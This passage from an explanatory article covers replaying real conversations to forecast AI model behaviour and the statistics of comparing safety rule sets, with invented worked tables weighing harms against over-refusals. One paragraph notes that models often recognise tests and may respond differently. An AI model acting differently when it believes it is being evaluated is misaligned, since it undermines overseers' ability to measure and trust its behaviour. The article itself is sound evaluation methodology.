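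Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations to find the source of the errors. The simulated rates still differed from the live ones because the test setup did not fully reproduce the live product. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 even with the mismatch, and says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

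Rates also varied a great deal while the same model stayed in use. For the median category, they varied more within one release than from one release to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Comparing the week before a rule change with the week after it can therefore mislead, because rates can differ by this much without a new model.

Each simulation covers only one reply. The opening may contain many earlier messages, but the previous model wrote the assistant's side of them, and the simulation does not show how the user would have answered the new model. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that result concerns average rates. It does not show that one reply is enough to test a safeguard that weakens over a long conversation.

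Replay has another advantage over written tests, which models often recognize and may respond to differently. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional test cases. Agents that use software tools are harder to simulate because an unreleased model cannot safely act on live systems. In an experiment with OpenAI's internal coding agents, another model simulated the tool results. When that model had access to the original code and records of past tool calls, an automated judge could hardly tell simulated runs from real ones.

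### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to publication. Three of the newer models each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on the WildChat replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

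*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found much larger forecasting errors for behavior involving tools and multi-step work, which is rare in WildChat. About two-thirds of the conversations used in the study had only one or two user messages. WildChat could therefore help an outsider compare how models handle a single question about medication, but it has little evidence about conversations that last for hours. OpenAI could measure the forecasting errors only by checking the forecasts against its private data, so an outsider applying WildChat to another company's models would not know how large the errors were.

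### Using replay to compare rules

OpenAI compared models, which differ in many ways besides their rules. To compare two sets of rules, a developer would keep the model and the conversations fixed and change only the rules. This is easy if the rules are in the system prompt. If the rules are trained into the model, the developer has to train two copies from the same starting point with the same methods, varying only the text of the rules and the training examples based on it.

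Each conversation then gets two replies, one under each rule set. Graders who do not know which rule set produced each reply might judge 1,000 risky conversations as follows (the figures are invented).

| | New reply acceptable | New reply bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Old reply acceptable** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old reply bad** | 70 | 30 |

The old rules produce 100 bad replies and the new rules 60, a fall of 4 percentage points with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 5.9. Two separate samples of 1,000 conversations would give a wider interval, about 1.6 to 6.4, because the difficulty of the conversations would vary between them. In 30 of the pairs, only the new reply was bad. Reviewers can read these to look for flaws in the new rules. Some will have happened by chance, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. Running the old rules twice shows how many disagreements to expect from chance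 alone.

Errors in the simulation may partly cancel out in this comparison, because both rule sets are tested in the same simulation. But each replay still keeps the opening of the original conversation. If a new rule works by steering conversations away from danger early on, replaying the tenth message of a conversation that already went wrong will understate the rule's benefit.

Replay measures responses, not harm to people, since nobody reads the new replies. To convert 40 fewer bad replies into a number of prevented harms, the developer must estimate how often a bad reply leads to harm from follow-up surveys or trials.

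### How much data rare events require

Finding no harm at all in a sample is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound that is easy to remember:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers read 30,000 conversations and find no severe harm, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 severe harms daily. Sheahan and Carroll give the same calculation for their 100,000 WildChat conversations, where a behavior with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Two rule sets that both produce no cases may therefore still have very different rates of severe harm.

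Comparing two rates takes far more data than bounding one. For rare events, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the two rule sets. Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The developer needs about 470,000 conversations in each group to detect a fall from 10 to 5 harms per 100,000 conversations. The two groups would then contain about 47 and 24 harms. Detecting a fall from 10 to 9 requires about 15 million conversations in each group.

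These numbers apply only if the developer finds every harm. If it relies on complaints and people report 2% of harms, it needs 50 times as many conversations, or about 23.5 million in each group. It needs even more if the same users contribute many conversations.

Counting bad responses where the rule applies takes much less work than counting severe harms. If a new rule halves the share of bad responses in risky conversations from 10% to 5%, about 430 risky conversations in each group are enough to detect the difference. A sensible plan is to compare the rules mainly on bad responses and keep monitoring severe harms, although the trial can detect only a large change in severe harms.

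### A worked comparison of two rule sets

In this invented trial, a developer randomly assigns users to its old rules or to stricter new ones until each group has had one million conversations. For simplicity, reviewers find every case, and the cases are independent. When a refusal causes harm, reviewers count the harm as well as the refusal. They judge over-refusals under both rule sets by one fixed standard.

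| Per million conversations | Old rules | New rules | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harms | 60 | 30 | −30 (−49 to −11) |
| Moderate harms | 400 | 300 | −100 (−152 to −48) |
| Over-refusals | 3,000 | 5,000 | +2,000 (+1,825 to +2,175) |

Each interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the two counts. Compared with the old rules, the new ones prevent about 30 severe harms per million conversations. Over 100 million similar conversations, they would prevent about 3,000, with an interval of 1,100 to 4,900. The new rules also produce about 15 additional over-refusals for each moderate or severe harm they prevent.

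Whether that trade-off is worthwhile again depends on the weights. In the next table, an over-refusal counts as 1 point and a moderate harm as 5. The table shows each rule set's total as the weight of a severe harm changes. Lower totals are better.

| Weight of one severe harm | Old rules | New rules | New minus old (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,200 | 7,100 | +900 (+414 to +1,386) | Old rules better |
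| 50 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 (−981 to +981) | No difference |
| 100 | 11,000 | 9,500 | −1,500 (−3,386 to +386) | New rules probably better |
| 200 | 17,000 | 12,500 | −4,500 (−8,232 to −768) | New rules better |

The old rules are better if a severe harm counts as much as 20 needless refusals, and the new rules are better if it counts as much as 200. If it counts as much as 100, the uncertainty comes mostly from the small number of severe harms, so a longer trial would help.

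A team that chose its weights after seeing these results could justify either rule set. It should therefore set the weights, or a range it considers reasonable, before the trial begins, when it also defines harm and freezes the grader. If the ranking changes within that range, the team should report that the trial did not determine which rule set is better.

OpenAI's simulation study shows how much a result can change even when researchers work openly. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, before seeing the live results. After seeing the results, they corrected errors in the figures for both simple forecasts, including a previous rate of 267.7 entered as 74, an error that had favored the simulation. In the comparison with difficult prompts, the p-value went from 0.13 to 0.006 and then to 0.047. The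 researchers published all three stages and do not treat the last result as confirmation. Without the registered versions, readers would have seen only a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The developer also has to decide in advance when to stop the trial. If it checks the data ten times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the difference looks significant at the 5% level, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. It can avoid this by analyzing the benefits only once, at a planned sample size, or by requiring much stronger evidence at early checks. Stopping because of harm should require less evidence. The developer might plan to end the trial as soon as severe harms under the new rules exceed those under the old ones by 15, even though the gap could be due to chance, because continuing would expose more users to rules that may be hurting them.
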